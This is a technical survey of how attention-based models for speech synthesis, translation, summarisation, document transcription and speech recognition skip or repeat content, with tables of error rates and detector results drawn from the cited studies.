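The invented matrix below shows a synthesiser reading "call me back" in four steps. Running totals are in brackets, and the rest of each row's attention goes to earlier sound.

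| Output step | call | me | back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.5** (0.5) | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| 2 | 0.1 (0.6) | **0.4** (0.9) | 0.1 (0.2) |
| 3 | 0.0 (0.6) | **0.3** (1.2) | 0.1 (1.0) |
| 4 | 0.0 (0.6) | 0.1 (1.3) | **0.3** (1.5) |

At step 4, the total for "back" is 0.3 plus the larger of 1.2 and 1.0, which makes 1.5. The path is "call", "me", "me", "back". All the weights in the table add up to 2.0, so the score is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75.

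The same calculation shows which failures the score can detect. In the first four rows of the next table, all of the model's attention to the text is on a single word at each step.

| Attention at the four steps | Speech | OAS |
|---|---|---|
| call, me, me, back | complete | 1.00 |
| call, call, me, me | stops before "back" | 1.00 |
| call, call, back, back | skips "me" | 0.75 |
| call, me, call, me | repeats "call me" and never reaches "back" | 0.75 |
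| equal weight on all three words | gibberish | 0.33 |

An early stop can get a perfect score because the path may begin and end at any token. A skip in the middle loses roughly one step for each missing token, although each token would normally have lasted several steps. The score is most sensitive to collapse. It would also detect the problem with the head described at the end of the previous section, which would score 0.01 because its small share of attention to the text was uniform over 100 tokens.

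Wang, Du and colleagues score each sentence by averaging the five highest scores among all the heads. This is risky because a head that always attends to the same text token gets a perfect score without following the text. On 400 hard sentences, the correlation between this average and WER had a magnitude of 0.638. It should be negative, since a higher score indicates better alignment, which should mean a lower WER. The correlation accounts for about 41% of the variation in WER, and the score's insensitivity to early stops may be one reason it is not stronger.

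### Rare disasters and worst-of-N

Occasional total failures and consistent small errors can produce the same mean WER. Suppose a synthesiser reads a text with a WER of 2% nineteen times out of twenty and produces nothing usable, with a WER of 100%, the other time. Its mean WER is 6.9%, though none of its outputs has that WER. A model that makes a few small errors every time could have the same mean.

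Most current synthesisers choose each sound token partly at random, so a synthesiser can succeed on a text with one random seed (the number that starts the random choices) and fail on the same text with another. Worst-of-N is the highest WER among N outputs for the same text. For the synthesiser above, the expected worst-of-N is 16% with three seeds and 41% with ten, so results are comparable only when N is the same.

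Wang, Durmuş and colleagues used ten seeds for each of 144 texts. For the smaller Qwen3-TTS model, the mean word error rate (WER) was 2.7% on texts under 500 words and 16.6% on texts of at least 1,500 words. The worst-of-10 WER was 5.4% and 35.2%, respectively. For voice cloning, they also report the share of outputs with a WER above 30%, to show how often bad outputs occur. This share rose from 5% when the model imitated a recording shorter than 15 seconds to 26% when the recording lasted about two minutes.

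A single score for a long output can also hide a short failure. The usual measure of voice similarity compares the whole clip with the speaker's recording, so a few seconds in another voice barely change the score. The same researchers compare eight-second windows and report the lowest score. With two-minute recordings, it fell to 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match. They confirmed by listening that such low scores came from a changed voice or severe distortion.

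Rare loops also make comparisons between speech recognisers uncertain. On Indian-accented speech, Ginjala and colleagues measured a WER of 19.0% (95% confidence interval 9.5% to 43.5%) for Whisper-large-v3 and 13.2% (11.8% to 14.6%) for the smaller Whisper-medium. The larger model's interval is so wide because a few loops account for so many of its errors. These recordings alone are not enough to show which model has the lower average error rate on such speech.

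### When the recogniser is wrong

Speech recognisers can add their own errors to tests of synthetic speech. Shen and colleagues found that the word error rate rose from 2.6% to 6.1% when their synthesiser spoke 1.5 times as fast, partly because the recogniser was not designed for such fast speech.

Repetition causes a worse problem, because many recognisers are themselves sequence-to-sequence models that can lose their place in repetitive input. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Repetition, Not Length*, a study of how synthesisers handle repeated words. They made audio with a known word count by taking synthetic clips in which a target word occurred once and joining 4, 8, 16 or 32 copies of each clip, with a quarter-second of silence between copies.

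| Recogniser | Trials with no text | Median share of the true count, where it returned text |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 60 of 108 | 0.25 |
| wav2vec2 (CTC) | none | 1.00 |

The researchers think Whisper leaves out later repetitions and ends the transcript because it relies on its own earlier output. When such a transcript is used for scoring, a loop can look like a correct sentence, and a correct repetition can look like a skip.

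The test somewhat favours the CTC model because it uses only clips in which that model transcribed the word exactly once. The silences also help the model. When a synthesiser said "very" many times without a pause, the CTC transcript ran the words together into strings such as "VERYVERY VERRYYVERY", where the separate words are hard to count.

On the synthesisers' real output, the choice of recogniser mattered much less. Transcripts from four recognisers, including Whisper, had the right count for 17.1% to 18.2% of the sentences with at least six repetitions. If Whisper lost three quarters of the copies in ordinary speech too, its figure should have been close to zero, so the joined clips were probably harder for it than natural repetition. For sentences of the same length without immediate repetition, the figures ranged more widely, from 82.1% to 94.3%. Using several recognisers is a sensible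 check, although they could still share an error.

### Why results from different papers cannot be ranked

The results for Tacotron 2 show how much a score depends on the test:

| Paper | Test | Tacotron 2's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 50 hard sentences, model trained on the LJSpeech corpus | 12 sentences (24%) |
| *ProDiff* | 50 hard sentences, LJSpeech | 7 sentences (14%) |
| *ProDiff* | 50 hard sentences, LibriTTS corpus | 12 sentences (24%) |
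| *Glow-TTS* | 100 sentences from an earlier paper | 3 errors |
| He and colleagues | 292 hard sentences, private corpus | 2,308 of 9,047 words (26%) |

*ProDiff* (2022), a paper on a faster synthesiser, followed Ren and colleagues in its choice of sentences and used the same training corpus, but found five fewer failures. Differences in how Tacotron 2 was trained, or in what listeners counted as a skipped word, could explain such a gap. *Glow-TTS* (2020) warns that its own results are not directly comparable with those it reports from an earlier paper, because different programs converted the text to phonemes. That difference can add or remove errors before attention plays any part.

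The same problem affects newer models. Liu and colleagues report an error rate of 8.1% for CosyVoice2 on difficult Chinese sentences, while Wang, Du and colleagues report 13.6% on a hard Chinese test set. The second group had retrained the model's language component from scratch on a public corpus, so the difference is weak evidence about either test.

Rules for excluding outputs also affect the results. Borodin and colleagues excluded empty or degenerate audio, outputs that reached their length limit, and a sentence type that the recogniser could not transcribe. The synthesisers were 76 percentage points more accurate on ordinary sentences than on repetitive ones with these exclusions, and 62 points more accurate without them. The conclusion is the same either way, but a 14-point difference could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models.

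Results are harder to compare between languages because Chinese tests usually count characters and English tests count words. The synthesiser may also be generally worse in one language. Borodin and colleagues tried to repeat their experiment in Spanish, but the model correctly rendered only 20% of the sentences that contained no immediate repetition. This was below the 50% minimum they had set in advance, so they drew no conclusion about repetition in Spanish.

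## Omission and repetition in translation, summarisation and document transcription

Errors in a translation are hard to define because a good translation may merge, split or drop source words, so many studies rely on human readers. In *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation*, Tu, Lu and colleagues (2016) asked two people to check 200 Chinese sentences that an attention model had translated into English. The model had left out 25.0% of the source words (under-translation) and translated 4.5% more than once (over-translation).

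Both errors could occur in the same sentence. In a sentence about airports, the model wrote "closed" twice for a single Chinese verb and did not translate the word for "were forced to". Most of the missing words came from long sentences with several clauses, where the model sometimes ignored a whole clause.

### Coverage as an input to attention

Older statistical translation systems kept a list of the source words they had translated. Each word could be translated only once, and the system stopped when it had dealt with all of them. An attention model has no such list, so Tu and colleagues added a softer version. Each source word $j$ has a coverage value, which starts at zero and grows with every output step $i$:

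$$C_{i,j} = C_{i-1,j} + \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\Phi_j}$$

The fertility $\Phi_j$ is the number of output words that source word $j$ should produce. The simplest version sets it to 1 for every word, and another version predicts a value between 0 and 2 from the word's encoder vector. Suppose a source word that needs two English words has received attention weights of 0.9 and 0.8. Dividing their sum by a fertility of 1 gives a coverage of 1.7, which looks like over-translation. Dividing it by a fertility of 1.9 gives 0.89, so the word looks almost fully translated.

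Coverage then enters the attention score at the next step:

$$e_{ij} = w^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + V h_j + U C_{i-1,j})$$

Chorowski and colleagues put their location term in the same place. Their term describes only the previous step, which is enough to keep moving through a recording. Coverage adds up all earlier steps, which suits translation because attention may jump ahead and then have to return to the words it skipped. The model has to learn the effect of $U$ in training, since the formula doesn't force it to avoid words it has covered. Tu and colleagues confirmed that words with high coverage did tend to receive less attention afterwards.

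A more flexible version uses a small neural network to update the coverage from the attention weight, the encoder vector and the decoder's state. The table compares the versions on translation quality (BLEU, averaged over three test sets) and on alignment error, measured against 900 hand-aligned sentence pairs.

| Coverage | BLEU | Alignment error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | 54.7 |
| Sum of attention weights | 29.4 | 53.6 |
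| Sum divided by fertility | 29.9 | 52.1 |
| Simple network, one number per word | 29.1 | 54.5 |
| Gated network, ten numbers per word | 30.1 | 50.5 |

Coverage with the gated network reduced the share of missing source words by about a third, from 25.0% to 16.7%, and the share of words translated more than once by two fifths, from 4.5% to 2.7%. It added 0.1 million parameters to a model of 84.3 million.

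Better alignment only partly explains this, since the simple network gained 0.8 BLEU while its alignment hardly changed. Tu and colleagues also tried penalising any difference between a word's total attention and its predicted fertility during training. This slightly improved the alignments but made the translations worse. They argue that an encoder vector also contains information about neighbouring words, so the attention on it does not measure how much of a single word the model has translated.

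Attending to a clause does not guarantee a correct translation either. A sentence about the basketball player Jordan ended with the team's record of four wins and eight losses during an injury. The original model left this clause out, and the coverage model mistranslated it as "with a team in the period of 4 to 8".

### Coverage as a penalty

Coverage can also help to choose between finished translations without any change to the model. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a beam search that adds this penalty to the length-corrected log-probability:

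$$cp = \beta \sum_{j} \ln\left(\min\left(\sum_i \alpha_{ij},\ 1\right)\right)$$

A source word with a total attention of 1 or more adds nothing to the penalty. The invented example below compares two translations of "please call me back tomorrow", with $\beta = 0.2$ and no length correction. The shorter one leaves out "tomorrow".

| | Complete | Without "tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|
| Total attention on the five source words | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 1.05, 0.05 |
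| Sum of logarithms | −0.33 | −3.10 |
| Coverage penalty | −0.07 | −0.62 |
| Log-probability | −4.00 | **−3.60** |
| Final score | **−4.07** | −4.22 |

The shorter translation is more probable, but the penalty gives the complete one a higher score. Almost all of the difference comes from one word, because the logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. A word that correctly has no counterpart in the translation would receive the same penalty.

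Without a length correction or coverage penalty, BLEU on an English–French development set was 30.3. The best length correction alone raised it to 31.2, and the coverage penalty alone raised it to 31.4. Using both at full strength lowered it to 27.2, so favouring long translations too strongly can also hurt. The corrections made less difference after further training that rewarded the quality of whole translations, raising BLEU only from 32.0 to 32.2.

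*Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) reports no further gain from a coverage penalty once the length penalty was large enough. Much of the coverage penalty's benefit in BLEU may therefore come simply from longer output. BLEU is a crude measure of omission, though, because one missing clause barely affects a score computed over thousands of sentences.

These methods also depend on an older type of model. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, points out that they need a single attention matrix between source and output, while a transformer has several. Decoder-only models pose a further difficulty because their attention to the source need not sum to one at each step. Omission is still a problem in such models, as Shao and colleagues found with LLaMA2-7B, but their remedy did not use attention.

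### Whether attention weights show alignment

Both uses of coverage assume that attention on a source word means the model is translating that word. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* reports how often attention in recurrent models agreed with a word-alignment program on the source word for an output word.

| Direction | Match |
|---|---|
| Czech–English | 78.0% |
| English–German | 77.2% |
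| English–Czech | 76.1% |
| English–Russian | 73.4% |
| Russian–English | 72.5% |
| German–English | 14.9% |

The program makes mistakes too, so the first five figures are compatible with fairly good alignment. In a sample sentence, the German–English model's attention was off by one position throughout, yet its translations were good. This is probably because a recurrent encoder mixes neighbouring words into each vector, so a model can learn to get a word's meaning from the vector next to it. Coverage might still work in such a model, because a skipped word would leave a gap in the attention one position away from the word.

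An attention weight also does not measure the size or later use of the vector it multiplies. Suppose a comma has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, while a noun has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. The comma adds 0.09 to the result and the noun adds 0.5, so about 85% of the result comes from the noun. In a real transformer the values are vectors, and later layers may amplify or discard their input.

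Researchers have therefore developed measures of source contribution, which trace each input token's effect on the output through all layers. ALTI+ treats the result of each transformer block as a sum of parts, one per input token, and follows these parts from layer to layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output, dividing each prediction among the source words and the earlier output so that the shares sum to one.

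*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) disrupts a translation model by adding an "unknown word" token to its earlier output, then uses ALTI+ to measure how much the source words contribute. When the token turned a reasonable translation into a completely different one, the source words contributed very little. Cases like this, where the output has almost nothing to do with the source, are the clearest test of what attention reveals.

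### Unfamiliar domains and small disturbances

Translation models can produce output that has little to do with the source text when the subject is unfamiliar. *Six Challenges* compared neural and older statistical systems, each trained on one of five domains: law, medicine, IT, the Koran and film subtitles. On medical texts, the neural system trained on medicine scored 39.4 BLEU and its statistical counterpart scored 43.5. On legal texts, which neither had been trained on, they scored 3.9 and 10.2.

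The neural and statistical systems also made different kinds of errors. Given the German for "Look around you", the neural system trained on the Koran wrote "Take heed of your own souls", and the one trained on IT wrote "Switches to paused". The statistical systems often left unknown words in German, as in "Schaue by dich around". A reader who sees only the output can tell at once that this translation failed, but not that the fluent neural ones did.

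Long sentences had a smaller effect. In English–Spanish translation, the neural system was better than the statistical one overall but worse on sentences of 60 or more tokens. On sentences of 80 or more tokens, its output was about 14% too short. Omission was not limited to long sentences. On an ordinary German–English news test, where both systems had the same BLEU score, the neural system dropped an estimated 5.9% of the source words and the statistical one 3.5%, based on an automatic alignment.

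In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) found that many common architectures could produce translations unrelated to the source, which they called hallucinations. Adding a single word to a familiar sentence could be enough to cause one. Training on additional, altered examples made hallucinations much less frequent. They also found characteristic patterns in the attention matrix and in measures of the decoder's stability, so the decoder may have been part of the problem.

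*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) connects the effect to memorisation. The researchers trained German–English transformers on different random parts of a small corpus. They counted a sentence as memorised if models translated it much better when it had been in their training data than when it had not. They then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random ones, and added each of 30 common words, one at a time, to the start of each sentence. At least one insertion produced a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences and one of the random ones. The gap shrank to 8 against 4 when memorisation was measured by exact matches instead of overlapping characters.

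Attention in the last decoder layer was more concentrated for the memorised sentences (an average entropy of 1.85 against 2.70). This is the opposite of the attention collapse in speech synthesis.

The same researchers then caused particular failures by adding 21,000 wrong sentence pairs, about 12% of the training data. In one experiment, they paired each of 21 German sentences with 1,000 different, unrelated English sentences. The resulting model produced repetitive translations for 16 of the 21. One translation used the phrase "has been in the past" twice. On the ordinary test set, this model scored 34.0 BLEU, slightly higher than a model trained on clean data, which scored 33.7.

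When they instead paired each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 unrelated German ones, the model tended to copy memorised sentences. It hallucinated on nine of 21 German sentences it had never seen, mostly by reproducing a training sentence word for word. The tests are small, but they show that the added training data caused the errors, since the models differed in nothing else. Both repetition and fluent invention can start with bad training pairs, regardless of how attention behaves afterwards, and a good average score can hide both problems.

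### Hallucinations on ordinary sentences

Deliberate disturbances make rare failures easier to study, but these failures may differ from those in normal use. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, therefore looked for natural errors among translations of 1.3 million clean German sentences from the same sources as the training data. They used several automatic detectors to select 3,415 suspicious translations, which professional translators then labelled. About 60% were correct, and 294 were hallucinations.

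| Type | Number | Example of output |
|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 118 | "The staff were very friendly and helpful", for a sentence about enjoying the view |
| Strongly detached | 90 | A hotel in central Stockholm, for a sentence about the price of bus tickets there |
| Repetitive | 86 | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia" |

Their definition of hallucination includes erroneous repetition but not omission, which they labelled separately. The numbers are a breakdown of the selected examples, not an estimate of how often the model fails in general.

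Only 4 of the 44 distinct fully detached translations were exact copies of training sentences, although others contained long stretches that were common in the training data. For each of 200 suspicious translations, the researchers generated ten alternatives by randomly switching off parts of the network, then used a quality-scoring model to choose the best. This raised the share of correct translations from 33% to 85% and made hallucinations a third as common. The model could evidently translate most of these sentences, and had failed because of what the researchers call "bad luck" during generation. Fully detached translations were the hardest to improve.

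### Detecting detachment from attention

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins flagged translations in which the model put most of its attention on the source's end-of-sequence token, and found that almost all of them were correct. Many researchers had assumed that this pattern meant the model was ignoring the source. A rule based on the share of source words that receive a total attention below 0.2, a simple form of coverage, worked much better. But flagging translations by the average log-probability of the output caught most of the same hallucinations and others that the rule missed.

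The coverage rule also flagged some translations that left out part of the source even though their attention was mostly diagonal and so apparently followed the source correctly. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can stop too soon while its attention is still correctly aligned.

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) later compared whole patterns of attention on the same translations in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*. They averaged the attention on each source word over the whole output, then calculated how much weight would have to move, and how far, to turn this distribution into one from a good translation. Their detector also measures the distance to a uniform distribution, and it outperformed earlier detectors that used only the translation model.

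*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) extended this to all six decoder layers and tracked attention from step to step. In hallucinations, attention moved about a third less between steps (0.082 against 0.124) and was more concentrated. For three measures, the table gives the AUC, the probability that the measure ranks a random hallucination above a random correct translation, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

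| Measure of attention | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| How often the same source word gets the most attention | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Distance from correct translations | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

In fully detached translations, the model attended most to the same source position at nearly every step, even while writing a full sentence. Repetitive translations looked normal on the first two measures, perhaps because attention can move while the decoder repeats a phrase, but they differed from correct translations in how attention was distributed over the source.

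The results depended heavily on the layer. For fully detached translations, concentration had an AUC of up to 0.95 in the middle layers but only 0.75 in the last. For repetitive translations, concentration in the last layer had an AUC of 0.37, which is worse than chance. Studies that examine only the last layer may therefore miss a clear signal in other layers.

### Attention against source contribution

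These results come from a single German–English model. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on translations in 18 directions by the multilingual model NLLB-200. The attention detector that had worked well on German–English was close to chance at detecting hallucinations. The researchers reproduced the earlier result on the earlier data, so an implementation error is unlikely to explain the difference. NLLB-200 puts a lot of attention on the end-of-sequence token, but leaving this token out of the calculation did not help much.

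Source contribution was more reliable. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022), by four of the same researchers, had already applied ALTI+ to the German–English translations. Low source contribution detected fully detached translations with an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.935 for log-probability. At a threshold that caught 90% of them, 67% of the flagged translations were fully detached, compared with 31% for log-probability. When repetitive and strongly detached translations were included, the two methods performed about equally well (0.85 and 0.83).

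Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They built two small classifiers that used the same features, calculated from attention weights in one and from relevance propagation in the other. They trained both on hallucinations provoked with misspellings, capital letters or inserted words, and tested them on natural translations from unfamiliar domains (EU legislation for German–English and talks for English–Chinese).

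| Detector | German–English AUC | English–Chinese AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Source contribution | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Model's own probability | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Attention is of some use for detecting hallucinations, but contribution is far more useful. The model's probability was useless here, although it had worked fairly well on familiar German–English text. The model gave low probability to correct translations with rare words and high probability to some hallucinations made of common words. A confidence threshold chosen on familiar text may therefore fail on unfamiliar text, where a warning would be most useful.

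Studies disagree about whether the source contributes less to hallucinations. Detection with ALTI+ is based on the assumption that the source as a whole does contribute less. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues found that it contributed slightly more to the hallucinations they had provoked. Those hallucinations differed in that a few source words, mostly near the start of the source, contributed at every step, and this pattern hardly changed as the output continued. The studies used different attribution methods and different kinds of hallucination, either of which could explain the disagreement.

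They also found that attention can be misleading. In hallucinations without repetition, attention changed more from step to step than in good translations, while source contribution changed less. Onyshchuk and colleagues found that attention changed less in natural hallucinations, so the pattern seems to depend on the model or on how the hallucination arises.

Omissions are a different problem for a detector, because every word in the output may be correct. In *HalOmi*, the best method for omissions measured how much each source word had contributed to the whole translation. The attention detector also worked reasonably well on omissions, despite failing on hallucinations. At least 17% of the translations in every direction had an omission and at least 3% had a hallucination, but the researchers had deliberately included many suspicious translations. They had also blocked the model from repeating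 four-token sequences, so their data cannot show how often NLLB-200 would otherwise loop.

Attention weights are therefore an imperfect guide to alignment. They can show that a model has ignored part or all of the source, but normal-looking weights do not prove that a translation is faithful. The weights also often look odd when the translation is good.

### Summarisation

A summary should leave most of its source out, so low coverage is not an error. Repetition is, and early attention-based summarisers often wrote the same sentence twice. In 2017, Abigail See, Peter Liu and Christopher Manning adapted coverage to this task in a paper called *Get To The Point*. Their model also feeds the sum of past attention back into the attention score, but adds a training loss at each step:

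$$\text{loss}_i = \sum_j \min(\alpha_{ij},\ C_{i-1,j})$$

If a source word has a coverage of 1 and now receives a weight of 0.8, it adds 0.8 to the loss. The loss doesn't penalise attending to a word for the first time or never using it at all. On news articles, brief extra training with this loss removed most of the repetition and raised the ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a human summary, from 36.4 to 39.5. Supplying the coverage values without the loss had no noticeable effect on repetition. In translation, however, Tu and colleagues had found that the coverage values helped and an extra loss did harm. One difference is that their loss required the attention on each source word to reach a particular total, while the summarisation loss only discourages returning to words already attended to.

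Coverage is a poor guide to whether a summary is true to its source, because a summariser can attend to the right sentence and still misreport it. Onyshchuk and colleagues applied their attention measures to 1,116 news summaries that people had checked for accuracy. The measures separated faithful from unfaithful summaries with a balanced accuracy of about 57%, where chance is 50%. MiniCheck, a model trained to compare claims with a source text, reached 70% to 74%.

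### Document transcription

Transcribing an image of a page is closer to speech recognition, because the output should contain everything in the input, in reading order. Models for this task are also known to get stuck in loops. Nougat, an encoder-decoder transformer that Meta released in 2023, converts pages of scientific papers into formatted text. Its developers found that it repeated itself on about 1.5% of test pages, and more often on documents unlike those in its training data. Once it started repeating a sentence or paragraph, it could not recover.

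To reduce the decoder's dependence on its own earlier output, they replaced some of the correct earlier tokens with random ones during training, so the model had to learn to continue from the page despite mistakes in the text so far. The number of failed pages fell by 32% on unfamiliar documents. The change did not alter the attention mechanism, so a good part of the looping must have come from how the decoder responded to errors in its earlier output.

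## Deleted and repeated speech in speech recognition

Attention-based speech recognisers must learn to follow the order of the audio, whereas CTC models, transducers and hidden Markov models follow it by design. Comparing them on the same recordings therefore helps to show what attention contributes to skipping and repetition. In the early comparisons, attention models left out most of the speech in long recordings and repeated parts of their output on repetitive or unfamiliar ones.

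### Long recordings

Chiu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of End-to-End Models for Long-Form Speech Recognition*, trained recognisers on 125,000 hours of YouTube speech in pieces of up to 17 seconds. They tested the recognisers on 296 videos of two to nine minutes, split only at silences, so some pieces lasted a few minutes. The standard attention model had a word error rate of 67.1%. Deletions made up 63.2 percentage points of this and insertions only 0.7, because the model transcribed part of a long piece and left out the rest.

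The researchers also tested a transducer and four kinds of monotonic attention, all with the same encoder. The basic kind reads the encoder vectors from left to right and decides at each one whether to stop there and produce output. Chunkwise attention also averages over a few vectors before the stopping point, and infinite-lookback attention over all of them. GMM attention ignores the content of the vectors. It spreads its weight under several bell-shaped curves, and the decoder chooses how far each curve's centre $\mu$ moves at every step:

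$$\mu_i = \mu_{i-1} + \exp(\kappa_i)$$

The exponential is positive for any value of $\kappa_i$ the decoder outputs, so the centre always moves forward. The table shows word error rates for three ways of dividing the videos.

| Model | Split only at silences | Pieces of up to 16 seconds | Overlapping 8-second windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 67.1% | 13.3% | 11.7% |
| Basic monotonic | 55.6% | 15.5% | 12.8% |
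| Chunkwise | 61.8% | 14.4% | 12.6% |
| Infinite lookback | 49.4% | 13.0% | 11.6% |
| GMM | 18.8% | 13.6% | 11.8% |
| Transducer | 12.0% | 13.2% | 12.3% |

Three of the four monotonic models still had error rates of around 50% or more on long pieces of audio. A model that cannot move backward can still jump ahead and skip audio. GMM attention did much better, perhaps because it measures each move from its last position without matching content. The transducer, which also moves through the audio in order, did best. It differs from the other models in that it can output blanks and is trained on all valid paths, but Chiu and colleagues did not test which of these differences matters.

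With overlapping windows, the model transcribes every stretch of audio twice. A program aligns the two transcripts and, where they disagree, keeps the word that lies further from the edge of its window. This doubles the computation, but it lowered even the standard attention model's error rate to 11.7%, slightly better than the transducer's best result. The attention model could evidently recognise the speech and failed only because the pieces were too long. Cutting the audio into shorter pieces without overlap works less well, because a cut can fall in the middle of a word and the model has less context. It raised the transducer's error rate from 12.0% to 13.2%.

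### Repeated recordings

Length and repetition caused opposite errors. *A Comparison of Label-Synchronous and Frame-Synchronous End-to-End Models* (Dong, Yi and colleagues, 2020) compared a transformer with a continuous integrate-and-fire (CIF) model. The transformer is label-synchronous, meaning it takes one step per output token and stops when it predicts the end, while CIF is frame-synchronous, meaning it takes one step per encoder vector and stops when the audio ends.

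CIF gives each encoder vector a weight between 0 and 1 and adds up the weights from left to right. When the total reaches 1, the decoder receives the weighted sum of those vectors and produces one token. If the first three weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, then 0.2 of the third vector's weight goes to the first token and the remaining 0.2 to the second.

The two models were about equally accurate on the ordinary test recordings of LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobooks, and AISHELL-2, a corpus of Mandarin read speech. The researchers then joined either different recordings by the same speaker or copies of a single recording. The table gives word error rates for English and character error rates for Mandarin.

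| Test | Transformer, English | CIF, English | Transformer, Mandarin | CIF, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different recordings, 20–30 seconds | 3.6% | 4.1% | 16.5% | 8.0% |
| Different recordings, 60–70 seconds | 11.5% | 3.6% | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| One recording, played once | 3.2% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Two copies | 4.2% | 3.5% | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| Four copies | 50.5% | 3.7% | 152.9% | 6.8% |

The transformer's additional errors were mainly deletions when the recordings were different, but most were insertions when they were copies, because the model usually transcribed more copies than there were. Repetition raised the error rate far more than length did. The Mandarin training recordings averaged 3.6 seconds, so if the test recordings were similar in length, four copies lasted about 14 seconds. The error rate on the copies was about nine times that on different recordings of 20 to 30 seconds.

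Dong and colleagues suspect that the decoder's states after each copy are too similar for the model to determine when to predict the end. They did not examine those states, but other features of the experiment support the idea. Both models feed their earlier output back into the decoder, so this feedback alone does not cause the loops. The Mandarin models were also trained to continue from their own predictions, which should reduce exposure bias, but the transformer still looped. Ordinary noise raised both models' error rates to the same level, about 18% in English and 19% in Mandarin, so CIF's advantage seems to come from tracking its position in the audio rather than from recognising sounds more accurately.

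### Unfamiliar conversations

Keung and colleagues found loops in the transcripts of short recordings that contained no repetition. Their models were trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks and tested on clips from the British National Corpus, for which people recorded their own conversations on portable tape recorders in the early 1990s. The table shows how many of the 39,323 clips led to output that reached the study's 200-character limit.

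| Model | Word error rate on clean audiobooks | Overlong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention model | 4.7% | 170 |
| Transformer from the ESPnet toolkit | 2.7% | 95 |
| CTC with a self-attention encoder | 4.8% | 34 |
| Hidden Markov system | 5.5% | 0 |

The ESPnet transformer was the most accurate on audiobooks but still failed on 95 clips, even though its training included a CTC loss, which encourages the encoder to follow the order of the audio. High accuracy on familiar speech therefore does little to prevent such failures.

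In a plot for one failed clip, the attention model's decoder went over the same stretch of audio repeatedly and got stuck near the end, whereas on a familiar recording attention moved steadily forward. This looks like a clear case of misaligned attention, but it is a single example, and the plot does not show whether attention got stuck before or after the decoder began repeating itself.

The 34 overlong outputs from the CTC model make it harder to blame the decoder's attention, because that model has no cross-attention and cannot return to earlier audio. Keung and colleagues attribute the problem to attention in general, since the CTC model's encoder uses self-attention. However, they counted these outputs by length alone and do not show that the outputs contain loops. A CTC model could also produce too much text by assigning letters to frames that contain only noise.

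The way beam search scores length was a large part of the problem. The attention model's search applied a full length correction, which can favour loops. Weakening the correction removed most of the overlong outputs but made ordinary transcription worse:

| Length exponent $\alpha$ | Overlong outputs left, of 170 | Error rate, audiobooks | Error rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 170 | 4.7% | 38.3% |
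| 0.8 | 66 | 4.9% | 38.6% |
| 0.6 | 26 | 5.3% | 38.8% |
| 0.0 | 11 | 6.7% | 40.6% |

The researchers chose the 170 clips because they failed at $\alpha = 1$, so the sweep would not reveal clips that fail only at another setting. Eleven still failed without any correction, so scoring is not the whole cause. Changing the beam width, or the influence of the separate language model that helped choose the words, had no effect.

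As a remedy, Keung and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the number of tokens from the audio, then cut off each transcript at 1.3 times the estimate, without changing the recogniser. Only 10 of the 170 outputs were still overlong, and the error rate on audiobooks stayed at 4.7%. The cutoff limits how much text a loop can add but does not prevent the loop, and the text before the cut may still be wrong.

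### Loops in current recognisers

The most widely used open recogniser is still Whisper, an encoder-decoder transformer that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet. Many newer recognisers instead pass the output of an audio encoder to an existing large language model. Ginjala and colleagues compared both kinds, along with a CTC model, on about 26,500 recordings of Americans reading prompts. In the hardest test, they replaced 30% of each recording with several gaps of silence.

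| Model | Audio compression | Word error rate | Inserted words | Share in loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | not classed | 57.8% | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | not classed | 36.8% | 10,365 | 35% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | low | 33.9% | 1,353 | 3% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | medium | 35.8% | 4,552 | 30% |
| Granite-Speech, 2B and 8B | high | 43.4% and 38.4% | 7,689 and 10,187 | 49–57% |

These totals count words, so a small number of long loops could produce them. Whisper-small inserted about 44,500 words in loops, and if each loop added 300 words, about 150 recordings would account for all of them. The researchers also let Whisper produce up to 440 tokens per recording, but limited the models that include a language model to 256. The higher limit makes Whisper's loops look somewhat worse, but it cannot explain a 38-fold difference from Qwen3-ASR. The CTC model had an error rate of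 58.9%, similar to Whisper-small's, but less than 2% of its insertions were in loops. This suggests that loops come from a decoder that builds on its own output, rather than simply from failing to recognize the words.

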